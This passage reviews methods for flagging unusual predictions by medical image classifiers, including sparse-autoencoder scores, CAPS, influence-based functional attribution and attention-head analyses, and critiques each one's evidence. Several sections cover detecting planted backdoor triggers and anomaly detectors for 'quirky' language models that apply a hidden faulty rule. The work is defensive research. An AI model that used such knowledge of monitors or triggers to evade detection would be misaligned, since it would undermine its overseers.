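The simplest way to use sparse features for detection is to compare an image's feature activations with the average for its predicted class. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues, 2026) does this with cosine similarity at several layers and averages the results. On a vision transformer trained on everyday photographs, the method averaged an AUROC of 92.4 across eight collections of unfamiliar images, compared with 89.4 for the Mahalanobis distance.

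Most of that lead came from images that look nothing like the training photographs, such as textures and handwritten digits. On the two collections that most resemble the training photographs, the method scored 72.6 and 87.3, almost the same as a refined Mahalanobis distance (72.6 and 87.2). These two collections are more relevant to medicine, because an X-ray that a network classifies for an unusual reason may look like any other.

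*Sparsity as a Key* (Oh, Shin and Kim, 2026) examines what happens inside the network when it misclassifies an unfamiliar image. The image activates the core features of the predicted class, but more weakly than a genuine member would, and it activates hardly any core features of other classes. The paper's score measures how activation is divided among the core features. Because the score divides by the total, it ignores overall strength, so an image that activates every core feature at half the usual level gets a perfect score. The method had a lower average FPR95 than the refined Mahalanobis distance (41.0 against 43.4) but a slightly lower AUROC (87.3 against 87.6).

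### CAPS

The main medical method of this kind is CAPS (class-conditioned activation perturbations), introduced in *When Confidence Lacks Concepts* (Chhetri, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026). CAPS takes the vector that represents the whole image in a vision transformer's final layer, pushes it towards the usual features of the predicted class, and measures how much that class's logit changes.

1. Train a sparse autoencoder on these vectors.
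2. For each class, average every feature's activation over the training images with that label, and select the 20 features with the highest averages.
3. Add up the decoder directions of these 20 features and scale the sum to length 1. This gives one direction v per class.
4. When the network predicts a class for a new image, add βv to the image's vector h, where β is the strength of the push.
5. Run the rest of the network and record the change in the predicted class's logit. Flag the image if the change is above a threshold that 95% of held-out familiar images stay below.

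All 20 features count equally in the sum, however strongly each one is usually active. The autoencoder only supplies a fixed direction for each class, and the new image never passes through it. Chhetri's team does not compare this direction with one made without an autoencoder, such as the class's average activation vector, so it is unclear how much the sparse features add.

### Why familiar images should move less

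Only two steps remain after the final layer. Layer normalisation subtracts the average of the vector's entries, μ, and divides by their standard deviation, σ. The network then multiplies the result by the class's weights w to get the logit. For a small push, the change in the logit is approximately

Δℓ ≈ (β / σ) × [w·v − (w·1)(1·v) / d − ((h − μ)·v)(w·(h − μ)) / (dσ²)]

where d is the number of entries and 1 is a vector of ones. The middle term disappears if the entries of w or v average zero. The first is then the same for every image with that prediction, and the last depends on how closely h points in the direction of v and of w.

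Normalisation gives every vector the same length. Pushing a vector further in the direction it already points therefore has almost no effect, while pushing it sideways turns it. If w has length 1 and its entries average zero, the formula simplifies to

Δℓ ≈ (β / σ) × [cos(w, v) − cos(h, v) × cos(h, w)]

with the cosines for h taken after subtracting μ. Suppose that β / σ is 1 and cos(w, v) is 0.9. A familiar image with cosines of 0.8 to v and 0.9 to w moves by 0.9 − 0.72 = 0.18. An unfamiliar image with cosines of 0.3 and 0.4 moves by 0.9 − 0.12 = 0.78. Chhetri's team found that familiar images did align more closely with v in all three of their datasets.

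The formula also shows that CAPS measures more than this alignment. Halving σ doubles the change, so an image that activates the network weakly can get a high score for that reason alone. cos(h, w) is proportional to the predicted class's logit, excluding any constant term, so for an image that points towards v, a lower logit gives a higher score. CAPS may therefore flag a patient with ordinary but faint signs of disease.

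### Results on endoscopy, retinal and tissue images

The endoscopy test reused the Kvasir-v2 landmarks from the NERO study, with 2,400 training images. In the retinal test, the network trained on 63,520 scans to distinguish healthy retinas from those with abnormal new blood vessels. The unfamiliar scans showed diabetic macular oedema (swelling caused by diabetes) or drusen (deposits under the retina). In the tissue test, the network trained on 75,237 microscope images of bowel tissue. The unfamiliar images showed tumour cells or the connective tissue around a tumour, both of which were absent from the training images.

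The table shows CAPS and six of the twelve methods the team compared it with. ViM combines activations with logits, and NECO is another score based on activations.

| Method | Endoscopy | Retina | Tissue |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAPS | 79.58 / 55.38 | 93.67 / 24.80 | 95.28 / 23.17 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.10 / 40.68 | 90.24 / 28.45 | 93.53 / 26.44 |
| ViM | 82.64 / 40.74 | 89.79 / 28.72 | 93.56 / 25.67 |
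| NECO | 59.96 / 71.86 | 84.81 / 36.38 | 94.67 / 23.84 |
| Energy score | 63.64 / 67.90 | 83.84 / 38.08 | 93.41 / 23.74 |
| Highest probability | 50.99 / 97.20 | 51.81 / 96.38 | 92.23 / 32.36 |
| NERO | 76.58 / 55.32 | 76.77 / 49.59 | 74.35 / 83.20 |

The first number is AUROC in percent and the second is FPR95. CAPS clearly leads on retinal scans. On tissue, its lead is only 0.6 points of AUROC, with no margins of error reported. On endoscopy, Mahalanobis distance is well ahead and accepts about 41% of unfamiliar images, compared with 55% for CAPS.

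Chhetri and colleagues attribute the endoscopy result to the small dataset, which they think gave the autoencoder poor features. CAPS was also more sensitive to β and to the number of features on this dataset than on the other two. But the team had first trained this autoencoder on GastroNet-5M, a far larger endoscopy collection, so it may have had more training images than the other two autoencoders. The Mahalanobis distance did better with the same classifier and the same 2,400 images, so the classifier's activations must contain information that CAPS missed.

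NERO did much worse here than in its own paper, where Chhetri and colleagues reported AUROCs of 90.8 and 92.7 on the same endoscopy classes. The classifiers were different, which probably explains part of the drop. The highest class probability, a simple score, also fell, from 90.3 and 87.1 in the NERO paper to 51.0. On the tissue images, that score reached 92.2 but NERO reached only 74.4, the lowest of all 13 methods, so a weak classifier cannot explain that result. Unfamiliarity with NERO is also an unlikely reason, since some of the same people ran both studies. NERO's earlier results evidently don't hold for every network and type of image.

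As in the NERO study, the unfamiliar images all show diseases or tissues that the network has never learned. None of the tests includes a case where the network uses a shortcut to diagnose a disease it knows, so the AUROC of 93.67 doesn't measure how often CAPS would detect one. CAPS could easily miss a pneumothorax prediction based on a drain. If a drain feature is among the 20 selected for pneumothorax, v points partly towards drains, and a push in that direction hardly changes the logit.

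### What one clinical expert saw

Chhetri's team also asked a clinical expert to review the features. For each feature, the expert saw a group of images that activated it strongly and one outlier, an unfamiliar image that the network had confidently assigned to the same class although the feature was almost inactive. Without being told which image was the outlier, the expert had to pick it out and say what the others had in common. The expert recognised landmarks such as the opening of the pylorus and the entrance to the appendix, and noticed that these were missing from the outliers.

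This is reasonable evidence that some of the features correspond to things a doctor can see. The paper doesn't report how many groups the expert got right, though, and a second reviewer might have described them differently. The outliers also came from different classes and often showed visible disease, so they might have stood out regardless of what the feature represented. The expert saw only images, so the review could not test whether the network uses the features.

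The expert's descriptions also included bile and faecal staining. Stool may be more common in images of the cecum, but it is not part of the cecum's anatomy. If staining features are among the 20 that define a landmark, CAPS treats a possible shortcut as part of the normal pattern.

### CXR-LanIC

In *CXR-LanIC*, Tang, Zhong and colleagues (2025) used transcoders to break down the decisions of a chest X-ray classifier. They trained the classifier on 205,845 images to recognise five findings: an enlarged heart, pleural effusion, fluid in the lungs, consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or pus) and collapsed areas of lung. They then trained 100 transcoders, each on a different random 95% of the training data. Each transcoder had 15,000 features, giving 1.5 million candidate features in total.

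The team kept features that were active on between 0.1% and 50% of images, seemed clinically relevant, and had strongest-activating images that looked alike. About 5,000 features remained, although the paper elsewhere reports 500 to 1,000. The team then trained a weighted sum of these features to predict each finding, with a penalty that leaves 20 to 50 features per finding.

This breakdown is well suited to comparing cases. Each pattern contributes its activation times its weight to the score. Of the 5,000 patterns, 900 represent medical devices or image artefacts. Suppose device patterns normally supply 5% of the score for pleural effusion, but 70% for one patient. A warning could then list the device patterns and show other X-rays that activate them, which would be much more useful to a radiologist than a distance alone. Tang and colleagues did not test comparisons with typical cases.

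The patterns also may not describe the original classifier. The transcoders receive the text of the radiology report along with the image, while the classifier receives only the image. A pattern might therefore respond to the report's wording, which isn't yet available for a new X-ray. The weighted sum is also a new classifier, so its contributions explain its own predictions, not necessarily the original's. The paper gives an average accuracy of 0.88 for the original classifier but no figure for the replacement. The team had not yet named the patterns or asked radiologists to check them, but planned to do both.

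### Small datasets, unstable features and reconstruction error

Training the same autoencoder twice can produce different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) changed only the random starting weights and found that 30% of the features matched between two runs on a large language model. Autoencoders that keep the k largest activations were less stable than those with the penalty term. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) reports a similar problem in a model of patient records, where only 21% of features reappeared across three runs. Two hospitals that build profiles for the same classifier from the same images could therefore flag different patients.

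The instability may matter less for some scores than for others. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on a small language model. Most features reappeared in nearly every run, and these carried most of the information the model used for its predictions. The unstable features differed between runs, but together they covered much the same directions. Methods that add up many directions, such as CAPS, could therefore be more stable than a feature-by-feature comparison, but Chhetri's team doesn't report repeating its tests with new autoencoders.

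However, the unstable features were also active less than half as often as the stable ones. An unusual prediction may well involve rare features, so a warning could depend on the least reproducible features in the dictionary.

Training sparse autoencoders on more data makes their features more reproducible. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared autoencoders trained on different amounts of data with a reference autoencoder designed for 500 million activation vectors. With 5 million vectors, reconstruction was nearly as good as the reference's, but only 2% of the features closely matched. With 50 million, 29% did. Medical datasets are much smaller. CAPS uses one vector per image, so even its tissue dataset provides only about 75,000. Medical images are much less varied than text and may need fewer vectors, but nobody appears to have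 measured how many.

Good reconstruction does not guarantee that sparse features are reliable or meaningful. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, trained autoencoders on 909,873 CT and MRI images. The features explained 89% to 94% of the variance in the activations of a medical model called BiomedParse, and 59% to 92% for an untrained copy with random weights. But the untrained copy's features recognised anatomy with an AUROC of at most 0.65, compared with 0.91 for the trained model's original activations.

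A profile made of an autoencoder's features omits whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Training minimises the average error, and a feature for a cue that appears in one image in a thousand would reduce that error very little, so the autoencoder may not learn one. CAPS avoids part of this problem by adding its push to the original vector, which keeps the information that the autoencoder would lose. But a rare cue without its own feature still cannot contribute to the class direction.

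Transcoders have similar weaknesses. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) found that many transcoder features in language models nearly duplicate single units of the original layer. These features reappeared across runs and responded to small changes in the input much as the layer did. The other features varied more between runs and followed the layer's behaviour less closely, so a profile that includes them may partly describe the transcoder instead of the classifier.

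## Comparing a case with trusted cases through shared parameters

The profiles described so far depend on someone choosing the right layer, units or dictionary. Another kind of test makes small changes to the network's parameters (its trained weights and biases) instead of comparing activations. If two pneumothorax predictions depend on the same parameters, a small change to them should make the network more confident in both or less confident in both. If one prediction depends on the lung edge and the other on a chest drain, a change that affects one may hardly affect the other.

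The test measures these effects with the loss, the quantity that training minimises. For a classifier, the loss on a case is usually −ln p, where p is the probability the network assigns to the case's label. A probability of 0.89 gives a loss of 0.12, and 0.79 gives 0.24.

### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how the loss on one case would change if training had given another case slightly more weight. Statisticians developed the idea in the 1970s, and Koh and Liang applied it to neural networks in 2017. Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, derive the formula in two steps. Extra weight on training case j shifts the trained parameters, and this shift changes the loss on case k. Together, the two steps give

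influence of j on k = −∇ℓ_kᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ_j

Here ∇ℓ_j is the gradient of the loss on case j, which lists how fast that loss changes with each parameter. H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how sharply the training loss curves in each direction.

Suppose a network has one weight for the lung edge and one for the drain, and the loss has curvatures of 4 and 1 along them. A training X-ray with a gradient of (2, 0) depends only on the lung-edge weight. Its influence on a new X-ray with a gradient of (1, 0.1) is −(1 × 2 / 4) = −0.5, so counting the training X-ray more heavily during training would lower the loss on the new one. If the new X-ray depends mainly on the drain weight, with a gradient of (0.1, 1), the influence is only −0.05.

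This calculation is impossible for a full-sized network. ResNet-18 has about 11 million parameters, so its Hessian has about 120 trillion entries. The Hessian also has no inverse, because some changes to the parameters don't affect the training loss. The curvature along those changes is zero, and inverting the Hessian would mean dividing by it.

Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid the Hessian by sampling many slightly different versions of the network. The probability of drawing a version with parameters w is proportional to

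exp(−β L(w) − (γ/2) ‖w − w*‖²)

where w* stands for the trained parameters and L is the total loss on ordinary cases. The first term makes versions that perform badly unlikely, and the second keeps all versions close to the original. The influence is then minus the covariance of the two cases' losses across these versions. To draw the versions, the researchers take repeated training steps with random noise added. They acknowledge that this procedure may not sample the intended distribution accurately, and that nobody has a rigorous way to choose β and γ.

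### Correlating losses with trusted cases

Keenan and colleagues turned this into a detector, which they call functional attribution. They replaced the training data with a trusted set, on which the network is known to work normally. A new case has no confirmed label, so they compute its loss for the class that the network predicted. The score is

s(x) = average over trusted cases z of corr(ℓ(z; w), ℓ(x, ŷ; w))

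where ŷ is the predicted class and the correlation runs over the sampled versions w. A low score means that the trusted cases do not account for the prediction, so the method flags it.

The table shows made-up losses on three X-rays for five versions of a network. The network classifies all three as pneumothorax.

| Case | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | Version 5 | Correlation with trusted case |
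|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted, uses lung edge | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.12 | – |
| New X-ray A | 0.21 | 0.27 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.99 |
| New X-ray B | 0.12 | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.04 |

X-ray A's losses rise and fall with those of the trusted case, which suggests that both depend on the same parameters. X-ray B's losses do not, so the method would flag it if it also had low correlations with the other trusted cases.

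Keenan's team uses correlation instead of covariance because the losses of abnormal cases tend to vary more. A case whose loss varied 20 times as much as A's but had a correlation of only 0.1 would have about twice A's covariance.

The method can work with few trusted cases, which would help with rare diagnoses. In one test with ten classes, the class-clustered version of the score reached an AUROC of 0.988 with 50 trusted images. The sampling used a separate set of normal images, which contained 2,500 images in the main experiments on that dataset.

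### The best-matching class may be the wrong one

The class-clustered version averages the correlations within each class of trusted cases and keeps the highest average, because a normal image should resemble at least one class. However, the method doesn't check whether the class with the highest average is the one the network predicted.

NERO's distance to the nearest class average has the same weakness. It can fail to flag a pneumothorax prediction based on a drain because the case resembles typical cases of pleural effusion. Keenan and colleagues do not test a version that measures distance only to the predicted class's average.

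Such mismatches may be uncommon, because images with the same predicted class share the last parameters before the output. A change to the pneumothorax bias, for example, affects the loss on every pneumothorax prediction, however the network made it. But the same sharing would also weaken a score based on the predicted class, since a drain-based prediction would correlate somewhat with ordinary ones. Keeping the last layer fixed and varying only the earlier ones might help. Kreer and colleagues note that their method can be restricted to some of the weights.

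### Results on planted triggers and unfamiliar images

Keenan's team tested the method on networks with backdoors, using seven types of trigger and four image collections. They measured success with the Defense Effectiveness Rating (DER):

DER = (fall in attack success − fall in normal accuracy + 1) / 2

where a negative fall counts as zero. If a defence cuts the attack's success rate from 98% to 8% and normal accuracy from 93% to 88%, the DER is (0.90 − 0.05 + 1) / 2 = 0.925. Doing nothing gives 0.5.

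The table shows results for networks trained with the trigger in 5% of the images. The last column gives the highest average among seven existing defences.

| Images | Mean correlation | Class-clustered correlation | Class-clustered concordance | Best existing defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.930 | 0.963 | 0.938 | 0.931 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.862 | 0.940 | 0.919 | 0.878 |
| Traffic signs | 0.976 | 0.899 | 0.939 | 0.896 |
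| Tiny-ImageNet | 0.784 | 0.831 | 0.914 | 0.863 |
| All 25 combinations | 0.890 | 0.910 | 0.928 | 0.833 |

The main result is 0.93 for the new method against 0.83 for the next best, STRIP, which blends each image with others and measures how the predictions change. The lead is smaller, between 0.01 and 0.05, when the new method is compared with the best defence for each collection. Its main advantage is that it works fairly consistently, while each older defence fails on some attacks.

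The 0.93 comes from the version that uses concordance, which is lower than correlation when two cases' losses differ in average size or spread. This helps detect triggers, because small parameter changes tend to raise the loss on triggered images more than on normal ones. But ordinary uncertainty also lowers concordance. X-ray A in the earlier example has a correlation of 0.99 with the trusted case but a concordance below 0.2, mainly because the network is less confident about it.

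The DER figures are also higher than a hospital could expect in practice, because Keenan and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the highest DER, both for their method and for the two competitors that score single images. A hospital could not do this without knowing which of its X-rays were abnormal. Rare triggers were much harder to detect. When only 0.1% of training images carried the trigger, the best single-image version of the method reached 0.63, against 0.59 for the strongest competitor.

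The image results do not show whether functional attribution detects triggers better than a distance between internal profiles, because none of the seven defences is such a distance. The team did make that comparison on language models, where functional attribution had an AUROC of at least 0.98 in all eight settings, while the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance ranged from 0.55 to 0.97.

The results on out-of-distribution images are preliminary and weaker. For these tests, the team tracked changes in all the class probabilities instead of the loss for one class. The table gives the AUROC in percent for images similar to the training data ("near") and for those very different from it ("far").

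| Method | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | CIFAR-100 near | CIFAR-100 far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functional attribution | 86.5 | 90.4 | 79.7 | 81.1 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2 | 89.7 | 58.7 | 69.4 |
| Highest probability | 88.0 | 90.7 | 80.3 | 77.8 |
| Nearest neighbours | 90.6 | 93.0 | 80.2 | 82.4 |

Functional attribution beat the Mahalanobis distance in all four tests, but did worse than the network's own confidence in three of them. Another version compares the test images with each other and with trusted cases, and it did better than all of these methods on the "far" images. This version needs all the test images in advance, so it would suit auditing past X-rays better than flagging a new one.

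Scoring 12,000 images with 2,000 versions of a small ResNet took about 25 minutes on a data-centre graphics processor, or 0.12 seconds per image. With 250 versions, which performed nearly as well, the time falls to about 0.015 seconds per image. A hospital that scores X-rays one at a time would need to store the sampled versions and pass each new X-ray through all of them. At four bytes per parameter, 250 copies of ResNet-18 take up about 11 gigabytes. Keenan and colleagues suggest first running an activation-based monitor that needs little compute, then using functional attribution only on the cases it flags. This saves time, but functional attribution then can't catch anything the first monitor missed.

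### Detectors on "quirky" language models

In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested whether detectors work across tasks. Their models, like those in the earlier Alice and Bob experiments, answer normally for one character and use a faulty rule for the other. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* had reported an AUROC of 0.95 for the Mahalanobis distance. But every normal question contained the name Alice, so a detector could do well just by recognising it.

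Johnston's team therefore used 16 names for each character. The trusted questions were easy and used four of the Alice-like names, while the test questions were hard and used 12 other names of each kind. For one model and detector, adding the extra names made detection worse or failed to improve it on every task except one. Some of the earlier success probably came from recognising the prompt, much as a detector for X-rays might react to a visible drain that the network ignores.

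The team tested detectors based on activations, sparse autoencoder features, and the estimated effects of altering attention heads. The table gives the average and best AUROC for four of the tasks.

| Task | Mistral 7B, average / best | Llama 3.1 8B, average / best |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 / 1.00 | 0.93 / 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.96 / 0.98 | 0.97 / 1.00 |
| City populations | 0.91 / 0.99 | 0.49 / 0.58 |
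| Sentiment | 0.49 / 0.76 | 0.53 / 0.74 |

Detectors worked well on the arithmetic tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. Llama never properly learned the faulty rule for several of the other tasks, which explains some of the failures. On the sentiment task, however, Llama learned the rule and detection was still poor.

Changing the type of profile often made little difference. Across tasks and layers, the Mahalanobis distance on activations had a correlation of 0.99 with a count of sparse features that never appeared in the trusted data, so both detectors succeeded and failed in the same places. Detectors based on altering attention heads were more independent, with a correlation of 0.60, but simply combining them with activation-based detectors did not improve the results.

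Keenan and colleagues tested functional attribution separately from these detectors, on a quirky addition task, and it separated Alice from Bob perfectly. This is weak evidence that it would do better elsewhere, because other detectors also reach 1.00 on addition. The test also used the original two names, questions of equal difficulty, and the version of the method that needs all the test cases in advance.

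### How far planted triggers resemble medical shortcuts

Keenan's team attributes its success with triggers to the shape of the loss. A small parameter change greatly affects the loss on trusted cases in "sharp" directions but has little effect in "flat" ones. A trigger that must not disturb normal predictions has to rely mostly on flat directions, so the loss on triggered cases varies independently of the loss on trusted cases. The team checked this in a network with about 12,500 parameters. The 208 sharpest directions contained 90% of the squared gradient for normal images, but it took the 1,605 sharpest to reach 90% for triggered images.

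This argument does not apply to most medical shortcuts. A network learns to use drains because they help it classify ordinary training cases. If many trusted pneumothorax cases have drains, changing the weights that detect drains will change the loss on those cases. Those directions are then sharp, and a drain-based prediction will correlate with much of the trusted set. The method is more likely to work if the trusted cases contain no drains, so its success depends heavily on how a hospital chooses them.

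Triggers are also easier to detect because they override the rest of the image. In the benchmark, the trigger makes the network assign a wrong class. In a pneumothorax dataset, however, most patients with a chest drain do have a pneumothorax, so the network may use both the drain and the lung edge. If each contributes equally and independently to the variation in the loss, the correlation with a case that depends only on the lung edge is 1/√2, or about 0.71, which may be too high to flag the case.

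*Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) shows that without assumptions about the training data, no method can tell planted triggers from natural features. The paper's detector assumes that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Good results on triggers therefore support using a method on medical shortcuts only if the method's assumptions also hold for those shortcuts.

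### Medical tests of influence functions

No published study appears to have tested functional attribution on medical images. Medical researchers have mostly used influence to find bad training images rather than unusual predictions. Jørgensen and colleagues changed 20% of CheXpert's positive pleural effusion labels to negative, then measured each training image's influence on the network's mistakes. The mislabelled X-rays tended to score higher, but many correctly labelled ones also had high scores. On handwritten digits, by contrast, one threshold flagged almost 90% of the wrong labels and only 0.4% of the correct ones.

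In *GRASP-PsONet*, Pal, Kamran and colleagues applied a related method to patients' photographs of psoriasis. Removing the 8.2% of training images that contributed most to errors raised the AUROC from 0.85 to 0.90, but removing 13.3% lowered it to 0.83.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) ran the test closest to shortcut detection in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees after adding a hospital tag, stripes or background blur to the images of one class. They then used a simpler model that imitated the network to rank the training images by their influence on each test image. More of the top-ranked training images contained the artefact when the test image did, but when the test image lacked it, the rankings gave no reliable sign that the network was defective.

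An automatic flag would avoid part of this problem because it scores every X-ray, so nobody has to guess which ones contain an artefact. But the artefact also made the top-ranked images more likely to come from the test image's class. Adebayo and colleagues warn that this could create false confidence in a defective network, and a score that treats similarity to the predicted class as reassuring could do the same.

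The team also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a network that classifies dog breeds. Participants who saw the influence rankings gave sound and defective networks the same median rating, 3 out of 5, even when told about possible artefacts.

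## Information a network holds and information it uses

The first condition for trusting a flag is that the internal profile captures how the network reached its decision. But most profiles described so far record what the network detected in an image, and a network can detect a chest drain without using it for the diagnosis.

A feature is present in a layer if someone can read it from the layer's activations. Researchers usually test this with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the feature from those activations. The network's reliance on a feature is the degree to which its decision would change if the feature changed. Reliance therefore depends on what the rest of the network does with the activations, as well as on the activations themselves.

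### A readable feature with no effect

Suppose an X-ray shows the edge of a collapsed lung with strength L and a drain with strength D. In the last layer, unit A has activation L + D and unit B has activation L − D. Both feed the pneumothorax logit with weight 0.5, so the logit is 0.5(L + D) + 0.5(L − D) = L.

| X-ray | Activation of A | Activation of B | Contribution of A | Contribution of B | Logit |
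|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung edge 1.0, no drain | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Lung edge 1.0, drain 0.8 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 |

The drain has no effect on the logit, but half the difference between A and B gives its exact strength. If few reference cases had drains, a distance between activations would flag the second X-ray. A distance between relevances would flag it too, because the drain raises A's contribution to the logit and lowers B's. Using relevance avoids this false alarm only if some unit represents the drain alone.

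A drain raises A and lowers B by the same amount, so it moves the activations in the direction (1, −1). Multiplying this direction by the weights gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = 0, so reliance on the drain is zero.

The training data may not determine whether a network relies on a drain. If every pneumothorax in the training set comes with an equally visible drain, then L = D in every case, and the logits L, D and 0.5L + 0.5D fit the labels equally well. Removing the drain from an X-ray with L = D = 1 would lower these logits by 0, 1.0 and 0.5. Fel and colleagues illustrate this with a two-feature classifier that used a mixture of both features after ordinary training. The three pneumothorax classifiers can share the same activations and differ only in their final weights, so a probe of those activations would give the same result for each.

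### How much a chest X-ray network holds

Networks hold a lot of information that nobody trained them to extract. An earlier study found that one can predict a patient's race from the internal features of a disease detector, and concluded that such networks probably use race in their decisions. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021) examined this finding in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*. They repeated the study's test on CheXpert, freezing each network and training a new final layer to predict race. They also tested a network trained only on everyday photographs and one with random weights. The table gives the AUROC for recognising each group.

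| Network | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to detect disease | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Trained on everyday photographs | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The network trained on photographs did as well on this test as the disease detector, even though it cannot have learned to use race for diagnosis. Glocker and colleagues conclude that passing the test is necessary but not sufficient to show that a network uses the information. They examined how their disease detectors arranged patients internally and found no strong evidence that the detectors used race, although they could not exclude weak effects. However, the detectors were worse at finding pleural effusion in Black patients.

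Newer models hold at least as much demographic information. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) reports that simple probes on RAD-DINO, a large chest X-ray model, predict a patient's sex with an AUROC of 1.00, age with 0.90 and race with 0.78. A search for suspicious information in such a model will therefore nearly always find some.

In language research, *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) had already warned that a probe cannot determine whether a model needs a property for its task. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) adds that a layer may hold information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) cites a 2021 experiment in which researchers removed properties from a model's representations and measured the effect on its behaviour. They found no correlation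 between how well a probe could read a property and how important the property was for the task.

### A head that attends to the corner

The same question arises for attention. In *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers* (October 2026), Joshua Muhumuza and Cornelius Kalenzi searched a vision transformer for heads that attend to the text stamped on chest X-rays, such as hospital codes and patient identifiers. The network had 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. It had learned from everyday photographs, and for the main analysis they used it without any training on X-rays.

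They ran 200 images from a public COVID-19 collection through the network. For each head, they recorded how much attention the vector for the whole image gave to each of the 196 patches. The tenth head in layer 8 (L8H10) stood out. On an X-ray with the text "D CLINO" in the top left corner, it put 34.6% of its attention on a single patch there, 68 times what an even spread would give. The highest figure for any other head was 12.4%.

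Muhumuza and Kalenzi then divided the average attention on nine patches in the top left corner by the average on 36 patches in the centre, where the lungs are. They called an image "spurious" if this ratio was above 2, as it was in 123 of the 200 images (62%). The ratio averaged 57.5 in those images and 0.77 in the other 77. In a second dataset, the NIH collection, the head favoured the corner in 158 of 200 images (79%). Similar searches in two other transformers found heads that favoured the corner in 88% and 80% of the COVID-19 images.

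The ratios make the effect look larger than it is. In the 123 images, the head gave each corner patch an average of 1.64% of its attention, so all nine together received about 15%. They would have received 4.6% if the head had spread its attention evenly. The ratio reaches 57.5 mainly because the head gave the lungs almost no attention. The paper later describes the head as putting 34.6% of its attention on text in 62% of the images, but the 34.6% comes from one image.

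To test whether the text drew the head's attention, the researchers first covered the corner with uniform grey. This increased attention to the corner, probably because the grey square contrasted with its surroundings. When they instead filled the corner with texture copied from around it (inpainting), attention to the corner fell in 158 of the 200 images. Attention to the lungs rose by a factor of 1.52 on average in the images where the head had favoured the corner, and stayed about the same (0.99) in the others.

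This is good evidence that something in the corner draws the head's attention. It is less certain that the text does, because inpainting removes text, edges and contrast together. Images in which the head attended more to the corner had more contrast there, but not significantly more edges, which text would be expected to add. The researchers call L8H10 a "corner-contrast detector". They grouped images by where the head attended and do not separately report how many contained text.

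### What persisted after fine-tuning

A hospital would normally train such a network further on its own X-rays, a step called fine-tuning. Muhumuza and Kalenzi tested whether this would stop the head from attending to the corner. When they trained only the last two layers, the number of affected images fell from 123 to 122. When they trained all 12 layers for 15 rounds, it rose to 125, and 121 of the original 123 remained affected. They conclude that fine-tuning does not remove the shortcut and may reinforce it, because the text remains useful for predicting the label.

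The first test could hardly have had any other result, because the attention of a head in layer 8 depends only on layers 1 to 8, and training the last two layers does not change those. The second test used only 200 images and a low learning rate, even lower for the earlier layers, so most heads might have changed little whether or not they were useful. A comparison with heads that attend to the lungs or the spine would have helped, but the paper doesn't report one. A rise of two images is too small to suggest reinforcement, especially as the average ratio fell from 35.6 to 29.2.

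### The null results

The researchers next tested whether L8H10 affects diagnoses. They used a different network of the same design, which someone else had fine-tuned on CheXpert to distinguish four findings from "no finding". They set the head's output to zero and checked whether the diagnosis changed more often in images where the head had favoured the corner. They then repeated the test with L8H10 and two other heads, L7H2 and L9H3.

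| Heads removed | Diagnoses changed, head favoured corner | Diagnoses changed, other images | p-value for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| L8H10 | 4.9% | 5.2% | 0.340 |
| L8H10, L7H2 and L9H3 | 9.8% | 11.7% | 0.532 |

Neither difference is statistically significant. Removing L8H10 from a second classifier, trained to detect pneumonia, also had no statistically significant effect (p = 0.435).

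Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that the network encodes the text redundantly. If many components carry the same signal, the remaining ones can make up for any that are removed, so the network would be using the shortcut, but the diagnoses alone would not reveal it. Other studies have found this kind of redundancy. Khakzar's team showed that removing one unit can activate another that restores the output, and Żukowska and colleagues found several overlapping circuits for the same class.

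However, the results fit at least as well with a classifier that does not use the text. The researchers argue that the test with three heads rules this out, because a signal that remains after all its known carriers are removed must have others. That argument assumes the signal affects the diagnosis. By the same reasoning, a null result with ten heads would be evidence of even more redundancy, so no null result could count against the theory.

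It is also doubtful that the two additional heads carry the information. Muhumuza and Kalenzi selected them because their attention was focused, but neither head put more than about 9% of its attention on any single patch, which the paper describes as comparable to many unfocused heads. They grouped the images using the original network, and they do not report whether L8H10 still favoured the corner in either of the fine-tuned classifiers.

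The samples were also small. Removing one head changed six diagnoses in one group and four in the other. These counts are compatible with a true difference of about six percentage points in either direction, which is larger than the overall rate of changed diagnoses, 5%.

### Why attention is not reliance

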